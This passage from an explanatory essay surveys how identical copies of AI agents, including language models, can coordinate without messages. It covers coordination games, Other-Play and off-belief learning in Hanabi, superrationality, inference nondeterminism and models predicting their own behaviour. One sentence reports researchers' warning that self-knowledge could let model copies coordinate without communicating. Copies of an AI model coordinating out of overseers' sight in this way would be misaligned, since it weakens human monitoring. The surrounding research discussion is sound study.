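The instructions also told each copy to maximise its own reward. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the copies' interests partly conflict, so a low score may reflect selfishness rather than a failure to coordinate. The plain matching and differing games give the clearest evidence about a team with one goal.

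A larger doubt is whether the copies had the same inputs. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the poor results in the differing game to the lack of any "player index to break the tie", but they describe querying the two copies "as Players 1 and 2". If the prompts included those numbers, the copies had different inputs and could have used a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action".

GPT-5.6 Luna's results suggest that something distinguished the copies from one another. Its three weaker types of game were the prisoner's dilemma, public goods and battle of the sexes, so anti-coordination was among the four in which it scored at least 0.86. Copies with identical prompts could hardly have scored that high. In the simple two-action game, they can't average more than 0, because independent choices from the same probabilities differ at most half the time. With *k* actions, copies that each pick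 one at random differ in (*k* − 1)/*k* of games, scoring +1 in those and −1 in the rest. Their average is (*k* − 2)/*k*, the most that identical prompts allow. Across games with two to ten actions, this limit averages 0.57. The payoffs in the actual games were less even, which would change the limit somewhat, but 0.86 is far above it.

If the prompts did number the players, the study shows that one commercial model could use the numbers to divide up roles and that several small open models couldn't. That would be a useful finding, but it would not show that copies can take different roles when nothing distinguishes them. The study also doesn't show that information about the copies helped, because it had no comparison group without that information.

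### A guessing game that punishes agreement

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a task with many rounds, so small differences between copies have time to grow. Each of ten agents guesses a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see each other's guesses or know how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

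If ten agents must guess numbers that add up to 55 and each guesses 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all move up to 6, the total is 60, which is too high. Agents that follow the same strategy go back and forth between the two. Riedl simulated groups in which every agent used the same deterministic search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range each time. These groups succeeded only when the target was divisible by the group size.

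Language models choose words with some randomness, and this helped. In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. Each additional agent reduced the odds by about 8%. A chance difference can also last in this game, because each agent's local history includes its own earlier guesses, so two copies that guess differently in the first round have different histories in the second.

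The main experiment compared three sets of instructions, with 200 groups for each. The plain set explained the game and recommended the midpoint strategy. The second also gave each agent its own persona, such as a quantum computing engineer. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess, consider whether they were tending to guess high or low, and adjust to complement them.

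The groups' success rates did not differ significantly, but their behaviour did. With personas, more groups contained agents that consistently guessed higher or lower than their partners or changed their guesses at a different pace. The instruction to think about others increased the number of such groups further. Only in the groups given this instruction, the guesses of three agents taken together helped to predict how far off the whole group would be in the next round. Riedl interprets this as a change from a loose collection of agents to a stable group with complementary roles.

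The roles seem to have been real, but it is less certain that they helped. Groups succeeded more often when their agents' guesses both carried overlapping information and complemented each other, but neither feature predicted success by itself. The third set of instructions may have improved performance by making agents more complementary, but the evidence for this fell just short of statistical significance. Riedl never gave the instruction to think about others without a persona, so the experiment can't show what that instruction would do for copies with otherwise identical prompts. All three sets of instructions also recommended the midpoint strategy, which pushed the agents towards the behaviour that makes groups oscillate.

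Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to escape the oscillation. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own search with feedback that depended on the other agents.

A persona gives each copy a different input, as a serial number does, but the copies had no instructions on what a quantum engineer should do differently from a cattle rancher. Numbered agents could follow a rule based on their numbers. Once they know that 5 each is too low and 6 each is too high, agent 1 moves up to 6 while the rest stay at 5, then agent 2 joins it, and so on. Their total reaches 55 in the fifth round of this, and no agent needs to know the size of the group or consider what the others are thinking.

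## What does sharing a policy add to sharing a goal and a training method?

Six drones from one manufacturer share a policy, a goal and a training method. To isolate the effect of sharing a policy, suppose two rescue services each train their own drones. Both use the same training program, simulated floods and reward for each person rescued, but they start from different random numbers and so end up with different policies. If a mixed team of their drones did as well as a team of copies, sharing a policy would add nothing to sharing a goal and a training method.

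Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error from a reward, make this comparison in games. The mixed team usually does worse, but how much worse depends on the task and the training method.

### Self-play and cross-play

In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself, and its self-play score is what it earns with such a copy afterwards. A *cross-play* score is what agents from separate training runs earn together. If *J*(A, B) is the average score when policy A takes the first role in a two-player task and policy B takes the second, then

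- the self-play score of A is *J*(A, A),
- the cross-play score of A and B is ½ × [*J*(A, B) + *J*(B, A)].

The agents in both tests have the same goal and training method, so the gap between the two scores measures how much a shared policy helps. Researchers who study *zero-shot coordination* (cooperating with a separately trained partner at the first meeting, with no agreed conventions) try to raise the cross-play score.

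Most of the gap comes from conventions, which are arbitrary ways of acting that work because the partners share them. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis et al., 2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Either side works if both robots use it, and self-play settles on one at random. Copies therefore never crash, while robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

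Agents trained separately coordinate even less well when there are more options. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees her action and guesses the number. The pair gains a point if he is right and loses one if he is wrong. Each pair that trains together develops its own code matching actions to numbers, and there are 4! = 24 possible codes. If all are equally likely, a Bob who uses his own code with an Alice from another training run guesses right a quarter of the time. They lose half a point per round on average, while a pair that trained together gains a full point.

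### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The players have no common names for the levers, just as Alpern's searchers have none for their telephones.

Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1 rather than the tenth, which pays 0.9. The random numbers at the start of training decide which of the nine they choose. An agent earns 1 point with a copy of itself, but agents from separate runs have only a 1/9 chance of pulling the same lever, so they average 0.11 points. They could earn 0.9 every time by both pulling the tenth lever, the only one that each can identify independently from its payoff alone.

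A shared policy is therefore worth 0.89 points to agents trained in ordinary self-play. Strangers can avoid most of that loss if they are trained to expect a stranger, since they can then score 0.9, only 0.1 less than copies. If all ten levers gave 1 point, strangers could average no more than 0.1, and a shared policy would be worth 0.9. How much a shared policy adds therefore depends on whether the task contains a choice that separately trained partners can each find on their own.

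As with the shuffled lists of options, copies keep their advantage only if they all number the levers in the same way.

*Other-Play*, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, leads agents to the tenth lever by scrambling the names during training:

1. The designers list the task's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leave everything else unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of swapping the nine equal levers among themselves.
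2. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent separately.
3. Each agent observes and acts under its own labels, and the program translates its actions back into the real game.
4. The agents learn from the reward as usual.

If an agent always pulls "lever 3", its partner's lever 3 is now usually a different lever, so the agent earns about 0.11 on average. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so agents that always pull it earn 0.9 in every episode. Formally, self-play maximizes *J*(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the policies for the two roles. Other-Play instead maximizes the average of *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ. In the experiment, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs.

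### Hanabi and the conventions that survive

*Hanabi* is a cooperative card game in which each player sees every hand but its own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed it as a test for agents that train together and agents that meet unfamiliar partners. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in ascending order. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that has it. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. Three wrong plays end the game, and a perfect score is 25.

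Tokens are scarce, so good players use hints to convey more than their literal content. If two players agree to name a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this". Self-play produces many such conventions, and they differ from run to run.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random starts. Their baseline was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the best self-play method for Hanabi at the time. Some agents also trained on an auxiliary task, predicting whether each card was playable, discardable or unknown.

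| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods perform almost identically in self-play, but the baseline agents lose nearly all their points in cross-play. One baseline agent named a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

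The symmetries in Hanabi are the 120 ways of permuting its five colours. Under Other-Play, a colour that one agent sees as red may be blue to its partner, so training rules out conventions like "red means discard" but allows those that treat all the colours alike. For example, Hu and colleagues found an agent for which every colour hint meant "play your fifth card", a rule that other training runs would not necessarily produce.

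Other-Play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with each type of agent, averaging 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small and preliminary, but it suggests that people could not have guessed the conventions that Other-Play training removed.

Treutlein and colleagues showed that the surviving conventions come partly from a flaw in Other-Play itself. Suppose two players each pull one of two identical levers, see the result and pull again. Their first pulls must be random. If they match, they can match again by both staying or both switching. Neither rule depends on the levers' names, and each works perfectly when both players use it, so Other-Play rates them equally. But after a match, a player who stays will never match a partner who switches. Other-Play can't make separate runs break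 such ties the same way, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may explain the gap of more than eight points for SAD with Other-Play.

Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-breaking function that all the players use to choose among equally good policies. They proved that this version is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had described it, where players can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels. However, zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without an arbitrary tie-break agreed in advance, so they concluded that this definition of the problem was wrong. Under their informal replacement, players may agree on the high-level ideas of a learning algorithm but may not share random seeds, parameters or code, all of which identical copies share.

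### How off-belief learning controls what actions mean

Conventions can also arise from what agents infer from each other's past actions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light with no effect on the score, lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can guess, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stop and gain 0.5. Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code for the pet. They score 10 with the partner they trained with, but about half the pairs from different training runs use opposite codes and lose 10.

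*Off-belief learning* trains each agent to interpret the past as if one policy had produced it and to plan for a future in which everyone follows another:

1. Choose a starting policy, usually one that acts at random.
2. Train a belief model, which takes what a player has observed and produces possible hidden facts, such as the player's own cards in Hanabi. The model assumes that all past actions came from the starting policy.
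3. When the learning agent acts, draw one of these possible situations, apply the action there and simulate the partner's reply using the new policy.
4. Update the new policy from the reward in that imagined situation, and repeat.

In the pet game, a random Alice would turn on the light equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from it. Stopping for 0.5 is better for him than guessing, which has an expected value of zero. Alice plans for this reply. Using the light would earn 0.5, ending the game would earn 1, and removing the barrier would earn −5 + 10 = 5. She removes the barrier, and so does the Alice from every other run.

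This first level rules out private codes but keeps *grounded* information, the literal content that the rules guarantee. If the rules require players to tell the truth, a card that a random player calls green is green. The resulting policy can then be the starting policy for a second level, where agents interpret past actions as coming from sensible players. Hu and colleagues proved that each starting policy leads to exactly one new policy, given a fixed setting for how much randomness the new policy keeps, so in theory separate runs with the same settings reach the same result.

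In two-player Hanabi, first-level agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, while fourth-level agents scored 24.10 and 23.76. Other-Play agents with the same network design scored 24.14 in self-play but 21.77 in cross-play. In the three-player game, fourth-level agents scored 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play agents.

If both players act once, at the same time, off-belief learning has no past actions to reinterpret and is the same as ordinary self-play. This weakness matters for the drones. Hu and colleagues get around it by training the players as if they took turns but could not see each other's moves. The order of turns can change the resulting policy, so the designers must agree on it too.

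### Same method, different code

A third way to make separate runs agree is to reward agents for keeping their choices random during training. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that a large enough reward makes a simple learning method reach the same joint policy from any starting point, so cross-play and self-play scores are equal. A Dec-POMDP (decentralized partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard model of a team that shares one reward but whose members each see only part of the situation. After training, the agents can act less randomly by taking their most likely action, and the paper reports that doing this set a new record for Hanabi cross-play between runs.

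But agreement does not guarantee a good choice. In the lever game, when a partner picks at random, each of the nine levers pays 0.1 on average and the tenth pays 0.09. This difference steers learners away from the tenth lever, the only one that strangers can agree on.

Most tests of these methods run one program several times with different random numbers, but two real rescue services might each write their own program from the same description. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated such separately written programs by building 22 versions of Other-Play, which differed in details such as the network's type and depth, its initial weights and the learning rate schedule. They trained eight policies with each version on Yokai, a recent cooperative benchmark, then dropped the 11 versions whose agents scored below 5 in self-play.

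Among the rest, agents from separate runs of the same version scored 4.89 together, and agents from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Changes to the code did not measurably lower scores beyond the effect of separate training. This is encouraging for rescue services that agree on a method, but the result covers only one game and one method, and the comparison left out half the versions.

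### Which tasks need conventions?

The table compares copies that have a good shared convention with separately trained agents that avoid arbitrary conventions. The Hanabi figures are for the fourth level of off-belief learning, and the other figures follow from the rules of each game.

| Task | Copies | Separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levers that all pay 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Nine levers that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
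| Cat or dog | 10 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Conventions matter most when several options are equally good and nothing in the task singles one out. They also matter when one agent has information that another needs and stating it literally is difficult or impossible. They add little when the task or its surroundings already determine the choice.

Driving shows how surroundings can do this. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, started with a policy that imitated human drivers in one city and adapted it to another through self-play on a map of the new city. Between Boston and Singapore, this raised the share of simulated trips that reached their goal from 42% to over 90%. Traffic keeps to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore, but the agents did not have to invent a rule about it, because the map included the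 direction of traffic. The training also penalised departures from the original policy, which limited the room for new habits. Separately trained drivers should therefore clash less than the swerving robots, although that is an inference from the design. (Each car also had its own destination and reward, so these cars were not a team with one goal.)

In Hanabi, first-level agents reach almost 21 points using literal information and no conventions, and the higher levels add about 3. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked for the conventions inside the policies. For every card played, they calculated the exact chance that it would fail, using only the literal hints and the visible cards. They then subtracted the actual failure rate from the average predicted rate and called the difference the *convention gap*. It rose from 1.57 percentage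 points at the first level to 21.68 at the fifth. Among people on an online Hanabi platform, whose community publishes and teaches its conventions, the gap was 26.16 points. A gap doesn't prove that players use a convention, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also creates a gap.

Players who rely more on conventions do not necessarily play better. The people averaged 18.52 points per game, while the fifth-level agents averaged 24.16. The conventions also interact. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked the agents' plays in a single situation with a large gap, the score fell hardly more than it would have from blocking equally frequent plays at random, partly because the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the separate reductions added up to only 0.77.

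The higher levels of off-belief learning also show that conventions need not be arbitrary. Separate training runs can produce nearly the same conventions if they start from the same literal meanings and add the same steps of inference. That is why sharing a policy adds only about a third of a point in the Hanabi row of the table.

When the options really are equal, removing arbitrary conventions leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, demonstrate this with two players who must pick the same card out of five, each seeing the colours and positions in a different arrangement. Other-Play stops them from learning "always pick green" but gives them no other way to coordinate, so they should match a fifth of the time. Benintendi and colleagues added a signal that shows each agent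 which part of the scene its partner is attending to, and the agents have seven steps to settle on a card before they choose. This method had the highest cross-play scores in the card game and in two more complex tasks. However, each agent receives its partner's attention map at every step, which amounts to a communication link, so drones without a radio could not use it.

### What copies keep

Copies don't need any of these methods to work with one another. They all have the same light code, so they can keep using it and earn 10 points where careful strangers earn 5. A manufacturer that trains its drones with Other-Play gives up some of this advantage so that they can work with other manufacturers' machines.

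But a shared policy contains a working convention only if something has made its signals and replies agree. Self-play does this, because the policy earns nothing unless they do. Language models have usually had no such training on the task they are given. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave several models the pet game and told them to aim for high scores with unfamiliar partners. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and so coordinated well with itself. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal it saw, but in Bob's place it guessed "cat" when the light was on. Two copies of it would win 10 points with every cat and lose 10 with every dog.

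In one failed game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then used its code anyway. Its partner, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, called the opposite code natural. Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical instance. This should have made using a code safer, but coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier in about 75% of cases to doing so in about 5%, and turned on the light for both animals instead.

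Even a single model can produce incompatible policies. In another part of the study, models wrote programs to play the games. When one program controlled both players, they coordinated fairly well. Programs written separately did clearly worse together. A model that writes a new control program for each drone therefore does not produce copies.

### When copies stop being copies

The advantage of a shared policy lasts only as long as all the copies keep the same policy. Suppose the radio is out for weeks, and two groups of drones retrain every night, each group on its own recordings of the flood. The groups started as copies and still have the same goal and training method, but they are gradually becoming cross-play partners. The change is immediate if an update reaches only four of the six drones before the radio fails.

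How much this would harm coordination can only be inferred. In the Hanabi experiments, the partners had never shared a policy, whereas the drones would start from a common one and might keep most of its conventions. But the drones would learn from different floods, while the Hanabi agents all practised the same game. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, build their training partners on the assumption that isolated groups can settle on different conventions, but they don't measure how quickly the conventions of a split group would diverge. The small effect of changed code in the study by Wolski and colleagues is reassuring only for agents trained with Other-Play. Drones that rely on arbitrary conventions could lose more coordination, and the drop in Hanabi scores from 23.97 to 2.52 shows how bad the worst case could be.

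A new version of a language model can behave differently from an older one in the same situation. Hayler and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier in the pet game far less often than the older GPT-5.2. A team that included both models would combine a cautious policy with a riskier one, even though the same company made both.

Sriraman and colleagues train agents to probe a new partner to find out which conventions it can follow, then steer it towards the best of them. That could help drones running different versions once they can observe each other again, but not while they are out of sight. Retraining could instead penalise departures from the last version the drones shared, much as Wang and colleagues kept their drivers close to the original human-like policy. But none of these studies used the penalty to keep separated copies compatible, and it would slow useful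 learning as well as drift.

The safest rule is for each drone to store the last version of the policy that the whole team confirmed having, and to use it for any task that depends on the others until they confirm a newer one. It can use its latest version for work it does alone. A drone that has received an update doesn't need to guess whether its partners have it too, because it uses the last confirmed version for shared tasks either way.

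## How well can one copy predict another by consulting itself?

The argument that copies need no messages works only if each copy knows what the others have observed. Even then, a copy may fail to predict the others by consulting itself. Suppose all six drones have confirmed that they run the same version of the policy, and they have received exactly the same inputs. A drone that can work out its own next action should be able to predict the others' actions too, but computers don't always produce the same output from the same input. And even if the drones do act identically, a drone may be unable to tell in advance what any of them will do, including itself.

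### One choice that settles all of them

In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a trillionaire's letter to twenty leading rational thinkers. If exactly one of them sends a telegram by noon the next day, that person gets a billion dollars. If nobody sends one, or several people do, nobody gets anything. The thinkers may not confer.

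Any argument for or against sending a telegram that persuades one of the twenty should persuade them all. The best they can do is to each send one with the same probability *p*. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is then 20 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁹, which is highest when *p* is 1/20, at about 38%. Itai and Rodeh's method for choosing a leader uses the same calculation in each phase.

Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrational. A superrational agent expects identical reasoners to choose as it does, so it compares only the outcomes in which they all follow the same rule and picks the best one. This does not mean that one person's choice causes another's. The post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes Hofstadter describing the argument as "simply a statement of faith that reasoning is universal".

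Copies need to assume less about each other because they run the same program. They will make the same choice if they also have the same inputs and random numbers, and if their hardware and software give the same result for the same calculation. If only their random numbers differ, they have the same probability of making each choice, but may choose differently. A copy doesn't need to know that it has copies for any of this to hold. It needs that knowledge only to use its own choice as a prediction of theirs. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, the knowledge made hardly any difference to how often language models matched.

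### A copy that simulates a copy

A superrational drone only has to finish its own decision. If the policy instead tells each drone to predict its partner by running the partner's policy, and then to choose the best reply, drone A simulates B, the simulated B simulates A, and so on. No simulation ever reaches a choice, so the real drone A never moves.

Fixing the depth of reasoning, as in level-k reasoning, stops this regress but can make the prediction wrong. In a differing task, suppose a level-0 drone flies to the mill, so a level-1 drone chooses the school and a level-2 drone chooses the mill. If the policy fixes the level at 2, A and B each predict that the other will go to the school, so both go to the mill. Each has assumed that its partner reasons less deeply than it does, but copies reason to the same depth. The prediction is correct only when one more step of reasoning would not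 change the choice, as in a matching task where every level picks the mill.

Copies can also coordinate by comparing their code, which requires no simulation. Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper *Program equilibrium* analyses games in which players submit programs that can read each other's code before acting. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The paper's simplest program for this game cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither could gain by submitting a different one. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* notes that Tennenholtz's programs were also "loop-free", so they always finish.

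This solution is fragile, because a stray space in one program would make both defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result. Each nested simulation then has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 5%, the chain averages 20 runs, the last of which cooperates, and the programs above it copy that result. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used mathematical proofs about the partner's code instead, so the two programs did not have to be identical. Shared random numbers also help. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that without them, programs that simulate each other can't achieve all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

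These methods were designed for players with conflicting interests. The drones have no such conflict, but they can still use the comparison. If A has checked, before the radio fails, that B's policy file matches its own, A can treat its own choice as B's whenever their inputs are the same, without simulating B.

### Same network, same text, different answers

The most obvious reason two copies of a language model can differ is that each copy picks each next *token* (a word or part of a word) by a random draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature 0, the program should always take the most likely token.

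Suppose that at temperature 1 the network gives "mill" a probability of 60% and "school" 40%. Two copies with separate random seeds match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Even a copy that knew these probabilities could predict its partner only 60% of the time, by always guessing "mill". At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and the copies match 57% of the time. They should match every time at temperature 0, or at any temperature if they share the same seed.

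For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times, so two answers drawn at random would be identical less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

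Rounding causes the differences. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a tiny change in a total can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

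The order of addition changes because the software, for speed, splits up sums differently depending on how many users' requests the server is processing together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests act as an extra input that neither copy can observe. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, a popular explanation for the changes, plays no part in the ordinary running of a language model. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also calls that explanation incomplete.

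The company rewrote the three operations involved so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26 after the change, or 42 seconds after some optimization.

Outputs can also diverge without batching. The tests in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, one after another, and the outputs still differed when the server reused stored calculations for text it had already processed. That paper also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Atil and colleagues found accuracy could vary by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0. So the differences can affect whether an answer is right as well as its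 wording.

Rounding differences can also make copies with a shared seed choose differently. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise barely changed token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but had a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If one copy gives "mill" a probability of 0.5999 and another gives it 0.6001, a shared random number of 0.6 sends only the second to the mill. Copies are therefore most likely to choose differently when their policy doesn't strongly favor one option.

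If each drone runs the policy on its own identical computer, other users' requests don't affect the results. The drones would still need software that always adds numbers in the same order, regardless of which calculations each drone has stored.

### A small risk at every step

A small chance of divergence matters more in a long task. If two copies have a probability *q* of diverging at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that they have not diverged after *n* steps is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

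| Chance of separating per step | Still together after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | less than 0.01% | practically zero |

In the Feynman test, fewer than 8% of pairs were identical after 1,000 tokens, which implies that a pair's average risk of diverging was at least about 0.25% per token. The risk was apparently negligible for the first 102 tokens and about 1.6% at the next one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) records the position of the first difference between runs as a "divergence index", which shows how long copies stay identical better than a count of different answers does.

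Once the copies write different words, they no longer have the same local history, because each copy's words become part of its input. This need not ruin a task. Few decisions would depend on whether a copy wrote "Queens, New York" or "New York City", for example, and both are true. For the drones, the relevant *q* is the chance of taking a different action, which may be much lower than the chance of using a different word. The designers could lower it further by having each drone discard its written reasoning after every decision and keep only the action, so that harmless differences in wording don't build up.

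### Can a model say what it would do?

Copies can act alike without being able to describe their behaviour. But they need that ability, or a substitute for it, when a plan depends on what a partner would do later or in a situation that has not yet arisen. For example, A may want to know whether B would turn back if the wind doubled.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether language models can predict their own answers. They gave a model a prompt, recorded its answer at temperature 0, and asked it in a separate session to predict a property of its answer to that prompt, such as the second character or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to make this prediction without writing out any reasoning first.

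Before any special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether a model could predict itself better than others could, they also trained other models on the same examples. Llama 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 31.8% of the time. Llama correctly predicted GPT-4o's behaviour 36.6% of the time.

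The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself: it works out internally what it would reply, then reads the requested property off that reply. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This could be a drawback for a drone that is updated before its partners, because consulting itself would give it better information about its new policy than about the one they still run.

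The ability was limited. Models could not predict the length of a long reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o). Binder and colleagues had warned that self-knowledge might let copies coordinate without communicating, but their training did not clearly improve models' performance on tests of coordinating with themselves.

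Later studies disagree about whether models have any special access to their own behaviour without being trained for it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical and checked whether each model also gave that sentence a higher probability. The answers and probabilities agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's answers predicted another model's probabilities better the more similar the two models were, and a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself.

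In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that, across several tasks, models without special training predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. In one task, models had to name a particular word among the first ten of the answer they would give, and their accuracy ranged from 38% to 60%. But Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity between models as Song and colleagues did, so a model may have predicted itself best because no other model was as similar to it.

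This objection hardly matters for copies. They are as similar as two systems can be, and a correct prediction is useful to them whether it comes from similarity or from special inner access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that Binder and colleagues' results could come from a model simulating its own calculation without representing its internal states as such. That criticism hardly matters for copies either, because simulation would be enough for the drones as long as it was accurate.

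Predicting another copy is particularly hard when the options are tied. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally suitable decision rules they would use, and all the models tested did only slightly better than chance. Copies face a similar task when they must make matching choices and nothing separates the options.

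### One answer or a general tendency

In the largest test so far, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) repeated Binder and colleagues' training with four newer models and confirmed that it helps a model predict a single answer. They also tested how well the models could predict their own tendencies, such as the subjects in which they were most likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They scored these predictions by the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

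| Model | Accuracy on single answers, before and after training | Correlation for tendencies, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model can learn to read off a single answer because the calculation that would produce the answer already represents it, whereas a tendency across hundreds of situations does not appear in any one calculation. They describe this hypothesis as untested.

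The main study covered 12 models and model settings across nine sets of tests. The models' descriptions of their own tendencies had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, which rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the same models' descriptions of "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with their behaviour, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. Recent large models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones. If A asked itself how often B would turn back in strong wind, its answer would probably describe drones in general.

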